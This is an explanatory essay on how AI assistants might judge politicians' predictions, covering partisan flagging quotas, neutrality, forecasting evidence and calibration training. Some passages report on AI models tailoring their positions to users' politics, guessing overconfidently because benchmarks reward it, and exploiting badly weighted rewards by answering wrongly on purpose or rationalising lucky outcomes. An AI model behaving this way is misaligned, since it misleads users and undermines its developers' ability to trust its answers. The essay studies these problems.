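A user sees one answer at a time and can't tell whether the assistant treats both parties the same way. Journalists and researchers can collect hundreds of answers and count how often the assistant calls each party's predictions doubtful. If the counts differ, people will hear that the assistant is biased, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that they will then find its answers less convincing. This gives the assistant's developer a motive to make the counts equal.

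Suppose two parties each make 100 predictions, and a prediction counts as far-fetched if, given the evidence, it has less than a 10% chance of coming true. Thirty of Party A's predictions and 50 of Party B's are far-fetched. An assistant that judges every prediction correctly will flag 30 from Party A and 50 from Party B. If its developer insists that it flag equal numbers from each party, it has to make at least 20 mistakes.

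| Flags for each party | Party A's reasonable predictions wrongly flagged | Party B's far-fetched predictions missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Flagging the same number of predictions from each party produces 20 mistakes, or one prediction in ten, if that number is between 30 and 50, and more if it is outside that range. Flagging 20 from each, for example, would miss 10 of Party A's far-fetched predictions and 30 of Party B's. The mistakes always help Party B relative to accurate flagging, either by excusing its predictions or by casting doubt on its opponent's. Voters could also no longer tell from the counts that one party makes more far-fetched predictions. And either party could make wilder predictions without being flagged more often than its rival.

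Real assistants make mistakes even without a quota. Suppose this one catches 90% of far-fetched predictions and wrongly flags 10% of reasonable ones, whichever party made them. It will flag 34 of Party A's predictions (27 correctly and 7 wrongly) and 50 of Party B's (45 correctly and 5 wrongly). Party B's supporters can complain that their side gets more flags, and Party A's supporters that about a fifth of the flags against them are wrong, compared with a tenth of those against Party B. Both complaints are accurate, although the assistant applies the same standard to both parties. Removing either difference would require a different standard for each party.

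### How the difference could be created

All of this assumes that 30 and 50 are the true numbers. Critics of fact-checking have good reasons to question that, and the same reasons apply to assistants.

The choice of which predictions to check can make one party seem less reasonable than another. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 predictions, of which 200 are far-fetched. A checker who examines 100 from each party could still find 30 far-fetched predictions from Party A and 50 from Party B. This would happen if the checker picked 30 of Party A's 200 far-fetched predictions and 70 of its 800 reasonable ones, which makes a far-fetched prediction about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as a reasonable one. For Party B, the checker would have picked 50 of 200 and 50 of 800, which makes it four times as likely. This can happen without dishonesty, because a journalist who finds Party B's ideas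 strange will notice its strangest predictions more easily.

Users choose most of the claims an assistant judges. If Party A's supporters often ask about their opponents' wildest statements and Party B's supporters rarely ask about politics, records of the assistant's answers will make Party B look worse. Those records would reflect who uses the assistant and what annoys them, as well as what the parties said.

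The choice of questions has changed a result about AI bias. Some of the Washington Post's questions treated views that most Republicans reject as right-wing, such as the view that the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Dropping questions where either side's supposed view had little support among its own voters cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers further, from 34% to 16%.

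Rules for counting repeated statements can have as large an effect. PolitiFact found 37 times when President Obama left out the condition on keeping one's health plan, and a researcher could count those as 37 errors or as one. If 29 of Party B's 50 far-fetched predictions are the same slogan, counting the slogan once leaves 22 far-fetched predictions out of 72, or 31%, which is almost the same as Party A's share.

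Vagueness can also make bad predictions harder to spot. It is easier to call "growth will reach 5% next year" far-fetched than "growth will be strong." If Party B gives more figures and dates, an assistant may flag more of its predictions simply because they are specific enough to test.

Even with a fair sample, someone has to decide which predictions are far-fetched, and the result can depend on which experts are chosen. Suppose 40 predictions from each party are in fact far-fetched, but the experts share some of Party A's assumptions. They accept 10 of Party A's far-fetched predictions and reject 10 of Party B's reasonable ones. An assistant that follows them will flag 30 of Party A's predictions and 50 of Party B's, as in the first example, and its developer may defend the gap as accurate. Equal numbers would be closer to the truth here, but a quota would not show which 20 judgements to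 change.

Partisan bias is a realistic worry for AI models. In the test of 20 models on findings from economics journals, the models were right more often when the result suited supporters of government intervention than when it suited supporters of free markets. In Tetlock's study, political experts barely beat chance at forecasting events, so their agreement on who will win a vote in parliament deserves less weight than economists' agreement on a tax cut.

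Not every expert judgement is partisan. The Chicago panel of economists rejected a forecast popular with the right, that a tax cut would raise revenue, and also saw little benefit in rent control, which is more popular with the left. When experts with different politics reach the same conclusion from public evidence, it is harder to attribute that conclusion to the choice of experts.

So a critic who sees 30 and 50 can reasonably ask how the developer chose the predictions and experts. The developer could answer by taking every prediction from both parties' manifestos, counting repeated ones once, and having experts judge them without seeing the party's name where the wording allows it. If the gap disappeared, the earlier difference came from the method, but forcing the numbers to be equal would be hard to justify if it remained. Statistical tests for unequal treatment can help to distinguish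 a real difference from one caused by the method, but only if the predictions they compare are similar.

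## Should the assistant decline, give both sides, give a verdict or give a probability?

An assistant that judges predictions will annoy some users however fair it is, so its developer may prefer that it not judge them at all. If someone asks whether the earlier invented campaign line, "My tax cut will pay for itself within five years," is true, an assistant could follow any of four policies.

| Policy | Sample answer |
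|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't judge whether a politician's prediction will come true. The candidate's website has details of the plan." |
| Give both sides | "Supporters expect lower taxes to encourage work and investment, and think the extra growth will replace the lost revenue. Critics expect it to replace only part, leaving the government deeper in debt." |
| Give a verdict | "False. Tax cuts like this one don't pay for themselves." |
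| Give a probability | "There's about a 3% chance that annual tax revenue will be higher in five years with the cut than without it." |

The 3% is made up, but it fits how economists have answered a similar question.

### Declining

Developers have good reason to be wary of letting assistants judge political claims, because chatbots can change political opinions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved people by roughly ten points. These chatbots were trying to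 persuade, so an ordinary answer about tax revenue would probably have less effect. Still, an assistant that declines to judge forecasts can't push millions of voters towards one that turns out to be wrong.

But declining isn't neutral either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. When an assistant declines to judge a candidate's claim, the claim goes unchallenged. Many people believe such claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that 93% of the Americans they first recruited held at least one of the six mistaken economic beliefs they studied. Many of those who discussed one with ChatGPT changed their minds, which they couldn't have done if it had declined.

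Assistants sometimes decline to take a position with some users but not others, depending on the users' politics. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, while Google's Gemma never took one. All six systems went along with users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to take positions, and their restraint on abortion reflects how their developers built them. The questions asked for opinions, but a developer who wants an assistant to decline forecasts should run the same kind of test.

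An assistant can decline to judge the forecast and still explain what the plan says. This is more useful than a bare refusal, but the assistant's choice of facts can suggest an opinion. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools. An assistant that replies with the current share may seem to endorse it.

### Giving both sides

People with opposing views can approve of the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and abortion. They define a neutral answer in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they choose the answer with the most equal approval from the two sides.

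The table gives average approval for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The answer with a paragraph for each side came closest to neutral on 60% of the issues, more than any other kind of answer the researchers tested. People liked it only slightly less than an answer that argued their own side. This is good evidence for giving both sides, which also respects users by letting them weigh the arguments themselves.

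However, Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values. The fairness of a tax cut is that kind of issue, but whether the cut will pay for itself is a question of fact. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". That objection is weak when the question is about values, but stronger when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

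A both-sides answer about tax cuts could cite real economists for each side. Equitable Growth's *A Question I Asked a Much Shorter Version of…*, a critical blog post, says that about 100 economists signed a letter claiming that growth would more than cover the cost of the 2017 US tax cuts. Jagdish Bhagwati, one of the best known, later backtracked, saying he thought it was normal to sign letters containing claims one didn't agree with. When the Kent A. Clark Center asked its panel of economists a similar question in 2012, none agreed. Weighted by each economist's confidence, 96% disagreed and 4% were uncertain. An answer that reported only what "some economists say" would leave out all of this.

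Adding those numbers helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 people how the same Chicago panel had voted on one of four economic statements. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. On a carbon tax, 93% of the panel had agreed with the statement and 2% had disagreed. When support was this lopsided, people who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less than those who saw only the votes did, and were less willing to let the economists' view guide policy, even though the exact percentages were on the same screen.

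Reminding people of the expert consensus on climate change, however, reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers, even when an article presented both sides (Northwestern University, 2022). The two findings are compatible, because stating the consensus can help even though opposing quotations weaken its effect. An assistant should therefore say how many experts hold each view and avoid giving a small minority equal space.

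When experts are divided, presenting both sides gives the right impression. Another statement Koehler used was that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. On the expert panel, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. On divided issues like this one, the opposing comments made little difference to how much agreement people perceived among the experts.

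### Giving a verdict

Some economists would call the tax-cut claim false. Austan Goolsbee of the University of Chicago answered the 2012 question with "Moon landing was real. Evolution exists. Tax cuts lose revenue." If the evidence is that strong, a cautious answer makes the claim look more open to dispute than it is. A one-word verdict is also easy to understand and remember.

Verdicts work best for promises that are impossible as stated. Suppose a candidate promises to raise $500 billion a year from a 2% tax on fortunes that total $8 trillion. Even if nobody avoided the tax, it would raise only $160 billion a year, so an assistant can say without a forecast that the promise can't be kept.

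The tax-cut line is different because it is very likely, but not certain, to fail. Bengt Holmström of MIT, another member of the panel, wrote that it "Seems implausible, but not impossible." Suppose an assistant calls predictions false whenever their chance of coming true is below 10%, and the average chance among them is 5%. Out of 1,000 such verdicts, about 50 will be wrong. A newspaper can add a correction to an old article, but an assistant usually can't correct an answer that someone read months ago.

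An assistant can avoid some of these reversals by judging the evidence instead of predicting the outcome. "The evidence is strongly against this" is still a clear verdict, and it remains a fair account of what people knew at the time even if the tax cut has surprising results.

### Giving a probability

A probability can distinguish a 3% chance from a 30% chance, while the verdict "false" could be used for either. Researchers can also score many of an assistant's probabilities against what happened and hold it accountable for its accuracy.

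But a probability is unclear if the question is ambiguous. The line about the tax cut has at least three readings, and an assistant might reasonably give a different probability for each.

| What "pay for itself" means | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the fifth year is higher than it would be without the cut | 3% |
| Total revenue over all five years is higher than it would be without the cut | 1% |
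| Revenue in the fifth year is higher than it is today | 95% |

A candidate's supporters could accurately quote the assistant's last number, and opponents its first. If the user hasn't chosen a reading, the assistant has to choose one and say so.

The assistant giving the number also has to be well calibrated, which is hard to check for rare events. Suppose that events an assistant calls 1% likely happen 5% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, there is a 36% chance that none of the events has happened and the assistant looks well calibrated. If each forecast takes five years to resolve, the error could last a long time.

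### Do published forecasts change what voters do?

Even an accurate probability can mislead people, and the best evidence comes from election forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the chance of winning, and others both. With the invented polls, a 55% vote share meant an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

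About 9% of people who saw only the chance of winning seemed to mistake it for the vote share, compared with about 2% of those who saw both numbers.

In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues tested whether forecasts discourage voting. They started from a standard model in which a person votes if:

P × B + D > C

Here P is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of winning, D is the person's sense of duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P, at least in the voter's mind.

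The researchers had 1,171 people play a game in two teams. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the forecast chance of winning moved 20 points away from even odds, the share who voted fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. Changes in the forecast vote share had no clear effect on voting.

Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight published forecasts of this kind, said that the experiments showed people were underconfident and that the paper should not have been published. He may have meant that people who saw an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70%, on average. But the same people overestimated the margin of victory.

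In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, Gelman (2020) compared this work with a similar study by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen. They too had found that people who see probabilities expect landslides, and also that people who see only vote shares make the opposite error and underestimate the favourite's chance of winning. Urminsky reported no statistically clear effect on voting intentions among 854 people. Westwood's team replied that 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, which leaves little room to detect an effect on intentions.

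Gelman, a statistician, concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger answer. People may not behave in an election as they do in a game where each vote costs $1. But information about who is winning has affected real turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls reveal much more about the result than a forecast made weeks earlier.

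Forecasts also influence people other than voters. A review of forecasting research, *Forecasting* (2020), notes that parties and investors follow them too. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mishandled partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Odds on the betting site PredictIt moved the same way, and yields on US government bonds rose for a short time.

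A forecast about a tax cut is less likely than an election forecast to discourage people from voting, since it gives them no reason to think their vote is wasted. But someone who hears that a tax cut has "a 20% chance of paying for itself" might think it will recover 20% of its cost. An assistant can prevent this by giving both numbers, for example "growth will probably recover about a quarter of the cost, and there's about a 3% chance that it will recover all of it".

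The same applies to questions about who will win an election. Before the 2026 midterms, local election officials were discussing how to explain that betting odds are not polls or vote counts, according to Fortune (2026). An assistant that quotes a market's odds could add the expected vote share and explain in a sentence how the two differ.

### If everyone asks the same assistant

A widely used assistant could also narrow the range of opinion. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that a few dominant commercial models could restrict the development of diverse viewpoints.

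If many people adopt the assistant's probability, their average estimate could get worse, even if the assistant forecasts better than most of them. Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance that a plan will work, and their errors are unrelated and typically 20 percentage points. Most of the errors cancel out, so the average estimate is typically off by only 2 points. Now suppose they all copy an assistant whose typical error is 10 points. This halves each person's typical error, but the average is now typically off by 10 points instead of 2. Prediction markets and expert panels work by combining separate opinions, so they would lose some of their value if everyone consulted the same model first. Real people already share many errors, so the loss would be smaller than in this example.

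Recent evidence also suggests the opposite danger, that assistants will tell different people different things. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared questions that differed only in their politically loaded terms. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT sided with every kind of user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position for everyone.

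Whether an assistant should adapt its answer to the user depends on what the user wants to know. A user's values can reasonably affect which arguments the assistant explains in most detail, but not the probability it gives. The assistant can leave room for disagreement by giving its reasons and mentioning serious forecasts that differ from its own.

An assistant can give both sides only if it will describe a wide range of views. *POW* (2025) measured how much of the range of possible political positions each of 27 models would express, and the results ran from 1% to 67%. A model at 1% would struggle to present a second side fairly.

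### Can an assistant be politically neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. Politics has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. Nobody can prove that an answer is neutral in effect or intent, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. AI adds other difficulties, because people with political views wrote the training data and rated the model's answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a biased answer.

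They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and list eight ways for developers to approximate it. These include refusing, presenting all reasonable views, labelling an answer as biased, and "uniform neutrality", which means treating users alike whatever their politics. Its opposite is "reflective neutrality", in which the assistant mirrors the user's leanings. That might suit someone who wants help expressing an opinion, but it makes no sense for a forecast. If the assistant tells a candidate's supporter that a promise has a 60% chance and an opponent that it has a 3% chance, it has badly misled at least one of them.

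The case against neutrality is weaker for forecasts than for opinions, because neither party decides whether a forecast comes true, and an assistant can estimate tax revenue without a view on what makes a good society. A well-calibrated forecast can still help one candidate, and someone still has to choose which claims to examine.

Philosophers have a related idea called neutrality of justification. A political principle is neutral in this way if the case for it doesn't assume that one way of life is better than another. Fisher and colleagues accept that this neutrality may be possible. An assistant could meet a similar standard by basing its 3% on the record of past tax cuts and never on an opinion about whether taxes are too high.

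Researchers also disagree about whether each assistant needs to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues suggest that many assistants with different, openly declared leanings could together give the public a balanced view. Stray and colleagues think society needs some AIs that both sides trust, since people might otherwise each rely on a source that suits them, but they don't want every AI to be neutral. Both arrangements could improve forecasts. Assistants with different leanings can expose each other's errors if they are built differently enough, and an assistant that both sides trust gives them a common estimate to argue about.

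Governments may try to decide how assistants should answer. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, considers a government that thinks chatbots are too liberal and orders companies to offer diverse viewpoints. Such an order could push assistants towards giving both sides even when nearly all experts agree on a forecast. Fisher and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could also violate companies' right to free speech in the United States.

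### Three harder cases

If the candidate with the tax plan loses the election and the tax cut never happens, nobody will find out whether it would have paid for itself. Nobody can then confirm or correct a verdict of "false", or score a probability. If an assistant is too harsh on one party's plans, people could detect this only after elections that party wins.

Because the tax cut didn't happen, the assistant should describe its forecast as untested and not count it as a success. If the assistant also forecast revenue without the tax cut, that forecast can now be checked. If it explained its reasons, other people can test them against similar tax cuts elsewhere.

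**The promise is outside the office's powers.** If a candidate for the Scottish Parliament promises to cut corporation tax, the assistant should say that the Scottish Parliament can't do this because the UK Parliament controls the tax. Declining would keep the most important fact from the voter, and giving both sides would treat the law as a matter of opinion. A bare "2% chance" isn't much better, because the voter might think the assistant doubts the candidate's sincerity.

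A verdict works well here if it is precise. "The Scottish government can't cut this tax itself" is correct, but "this won't happen" goes too far, because the UK Parliament could cut the tax or hand over the power. In 2015 Parliament passed an act to let Northern Ireland set its own rate. The assistant should state the legal position first, then say what the UK Parliament would have to do and how likely that looks.

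**Official bodies disagree.** If the finance ministry says that growth will recover 110% of a tax cut's cost and the independent budget office says 30%, the assistant should first check whether they are measuring the same thing. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, publishes estimates with and without a tax cut's effects on the economy. It warns that the long-run change in revenue can differ considerably from the ten-year change, because economic effects take time to build up.

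If the two bodies really disagree, giving only a verdict hides the disagreement. Averaging their figures gives 70%, which neither of them believes. A probability can take both into account. Suppose the tax cut has a 5% chance of paying for itself if the budget office's assumptions are right, and a 60% chance if the ministry's are. If the assistant gives the budget office a weight of 90% because of its better record, the probability is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 10%. With equal weights, it is about 33%. Because the weights change the answer so much, the assistant should tell the user which body it trusts more and why.

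### A mixed policy

None of the four policies works for every question, but an assistant can combine them. It can check the factual parts, report the main forecasts along with how well similar ones have done, and say what the result depends on. If the user asks for a probability, it should give one. For the tax-cut line, an answer might be:

"The tax cuts are very unlikely to pay for themselves. The published plan cuts income tax rates but includes no other source of revenue. In 2017 the Treasury expected growth from tax cuts and other reforms to cover the cuts' cost, while Congress's tax committee expected growth to cover about a quarter of it. The evidence since then is much closer to the committee's forecast. The result this time depends on which taxes fall and how spending changes. Some people support tax cuts even if they lose revenue."

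If the user then asks how unlikely that is, the assistant can say, "About 3%, if you mean that revenue in the fifth year will be higher than it would be without the cut."

The first answer is nearly eight times as long as the one-line verdict. Many people will read only the beginning, so the first words have to give the right impression on their own. A longer answer also gives the assistant more chances to make mistakes. Science News reported that the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to persuade people with lots of facts. An assistant should therefore include only a few facts and check each one.

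In the study by Stray and colleagues, people also praised balanced answers less often than ordinary ones for being clear and concise. If the assistant waits for the user to ask for a number, a user who doesn't ask is left with "very unlikely", which could mean 1% to one reader and 15% to another. Waiting makes more sense when the claim has several readings, because the assistant can first find out which one the user means. If the question is already precise, such as whether a bill will pass by June, the assistant could give the number straight away.

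The assistant doesn't need to give a full analysis every time. It can dismiss an arithmetically impossible promise in a sentence, and it can just set out the arguments when someone asks whether a tax is fair. But it has to make these choices the same way for every party.

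## How can a model be trained to hedge and abstain at the right times?

An assistant needs to judge its own certainty well to decide whether to give a prediction a 3% chance, ask what the user means by it or decline to assess it. Developers can train for this, but much of the usual training makes models worse at it by rewarding guessing.

### Why models guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points per question by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

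Judging models only by how many questions they get right can make the less reliable of two models look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more of them right than GPT-5-mini did, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

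The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text, also produces false answers. If an obscure person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model learns what a birthday looks like but doesn't reliably learn the right date. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that if 20% of birthdays appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result of a future vote doesn't appear in the training text, but unlike a birthday, it follows patterns, such as how often majority governments pass their bills. A model can therefore learn to estimate its probability.

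### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

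The table applies the rule to two verdicts. The first, that a tax cut won't pay for itself, has a 97% chance of being right. The second, that a candidate won't keep a promise, has an 85% chance of being right.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for the tax-cut verdict | Expected score for the promise verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
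| 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

At the strictest threshold, the assistant should still give a verdict on the tax cut but not on the promise. OpenAI's published ranking places abstaining above answering wrongly but doesn't include the size of the difference, which a threshold sets.

Kalai and colleagues also want each test question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, as some exams do, so that a model can adjust how much it guesses. They tried this on four leading models from late 2025, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't include a penalty, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer might have rejected it. When the questions included the credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped the other three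 models too.

The models abstained more as the penalty for a mistake rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even after being told the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question. Thresholds are also a problem for forecasts, because an assistant that gives a bill a 60% chance of passing would have to abstain at a threshold of 75%, even though its estimate is useful. Developers can use a threshold to train a model to give verdicts, but if they want good probabilities, they have to reward the model for the accuracy of the probabilities it states.

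### Rewarding the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a reward based on the Brier score. The model works through a question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Software then checks the answer and calculates:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer scores −0.64 with 80% confidence, but only −0.09 with 30% confidence. The model attempts each question several times, and the training program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

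Because the scoring rule is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its real chance of being right, p. That reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model can't gain by deliberately choosing a worse answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

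| Training | Right answers | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Conventional training produced a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain. The new reward nearly removed the error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34.

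The last column matters most for politics. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so a model that learned calibration from trivia may not be calibrated on campaign promises. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence in competing answers could also add up to more than 100%, as if it gave each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning.

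Developers need to balance the reward for correct answers carefully with the reward for calibrated confidence. If they reward only the confidence, a model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence-only reward in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, accuracy fell almost to zero.

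They also tried doubling the weight on confidence. An honest model's expected score is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so a model scores better on hard questions by giving one. On a set of questions like Damani's, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. With the original weights, accuracy hardly changed.

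A yes-or-no forecast avoids this problem because the model can't substitute an answer that is sure to be wrong. If the question is whether a bill will pass by June, the model has to give a probability for that event. The problem can return when an assistant chooses what to predict, because it could protect its score by predicting only that "the economy will face challenges".

Tan and colleagues also show that Damani's confidence reward is exactly a weighted sum of scores under threshold penalties. A stated confidence of 80% is scored as if the model had answered at every threshold below 0.8 and abstained at every threshold above it, and the score at each threshold t is weighted by 2(1 − t). A developer who uses this reward therefore doesn't have to guess which threshold suits every user.

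Several newer papers try to make models' confidence estimates more informative. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to state only a handful of confidence levels, even after Brier-type training, so right and wrong answers often receive the same number. Instead of a written number, their method uses the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to two reserved symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and trains that ratio directly. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and programming.

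*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same clustering and adds an earlier training stage with examples spread across the full range of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Finer numbers would help with political promises, because a model that gives every doubtful promise a 10% chance can't distinguish a 3% chance from a 15% one.

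Training can also change which mistakes remain. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model had stated low confidence in most of the answers it got wrong after calibration training. An assistant with that pattern would still make bad forecasts, but it would usually warn the user that its confidence was low.

### Training on questions that have resolved

Unlike a maths answer, which a program can mark immediately, a forecast can't be marked until the outcome is known. Developers avoid the wait by training the model on questions that have already resolved and giving it only information from before the outcome. The model states a probability and is rewarded according to its Brier score.

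*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) is an early example. It tested a trained system on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with news headlines up to the date of each forecast. The system's combined forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the leading reasoning models of the time.

That model was given its headlines, so it couldn't learn from the reward what to look for. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model that searched the web while training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to make fewer search attempts, down from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is far too small to show which model forecasts better, and both scores are close to 0.25, the ordinary Brier score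 for always answering 50%. The more useful result is that the small model matched a much larger one at about 5% of the cost.

Promises change as bills move through parliament, so an assistant must also learn when to revise a forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on forecasts of the same event made at several dates. For a pension bill, the model might make forecasts when the government publishes it, after the first vote and a week before the final vote. This provides more training examples per outcome, although three forecasts of one bill are less informative than forecasts of three different bills.

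*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a review of this research, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. Suppose the evidence gives a coalition a 30% chance of collapsing, and it does. If the model answered 90% in one attempt because of a rumour and 30% in another, the 90% answer scores better, and training strengthens the reasoning behind it. Over thousands of questions, trusting rumours will lose more points than it gains, but a developer with only a few hundred political questions can't rely on that.

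### Training whole answers

Voters usually read a few paragraphs, and the wording can mislead them even if the model's own estimate is good. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a way to train the whole passage. It works as follows:

1. The training program picks a broad question and a related narrow one whose answer it knows.
2. The model writes a passage in reply to the broad question without seeing the narrow one.
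3. A second AI model, standing in for a reader, uses the passage to give probabilities for the possible answers to the narrow question.
4. The model that wrote the passage earns a higher reward the more probability this reader gave to the right answer.

In politics, the broad question might be what a past tax plan was likely to do, and the narrow one whether revenue rose the following year. A passage that says only that "experts disagree and much remains uncertain" teaches the simulated reader little and usually gets a mediocre reward, while one that makes a failed forecast sound certain gets a very low reward. The model does best with wording that conveys how strong the evidence is.

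The method depends on how well the simulated reader represents real people. Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages interpret hedges differently, so a developer would have to compare the simulated reader with real speakers of each language.

Tan and colleagues mention another approach, which attaches a confidence level to each sentence and scores that level by whether the sentence is correct. This would suit answers that combine facts and forecasts, because an assistant could be almost certain of what a budget office projected and much less sure that the projection will be right.

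### Rewarding character traits

Anthropic also uses "character training", in which it writes down traits it wants a model to have and rewards answers that come closer to them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some traits it has used since early 2024. Under one, the model should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under another, it should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

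Training on traits like these can make an assistant's tone fairer, but it rewards manner rather than accuracy. Suppose a candidate promises 3% growth, and the evidence supports a 20% chance of that happening. Two answers describe the arguments politely and in neutral terms, but one puts the chance at 20% and the other at 60%. Both fit the traits equally well and earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from it which number is right.

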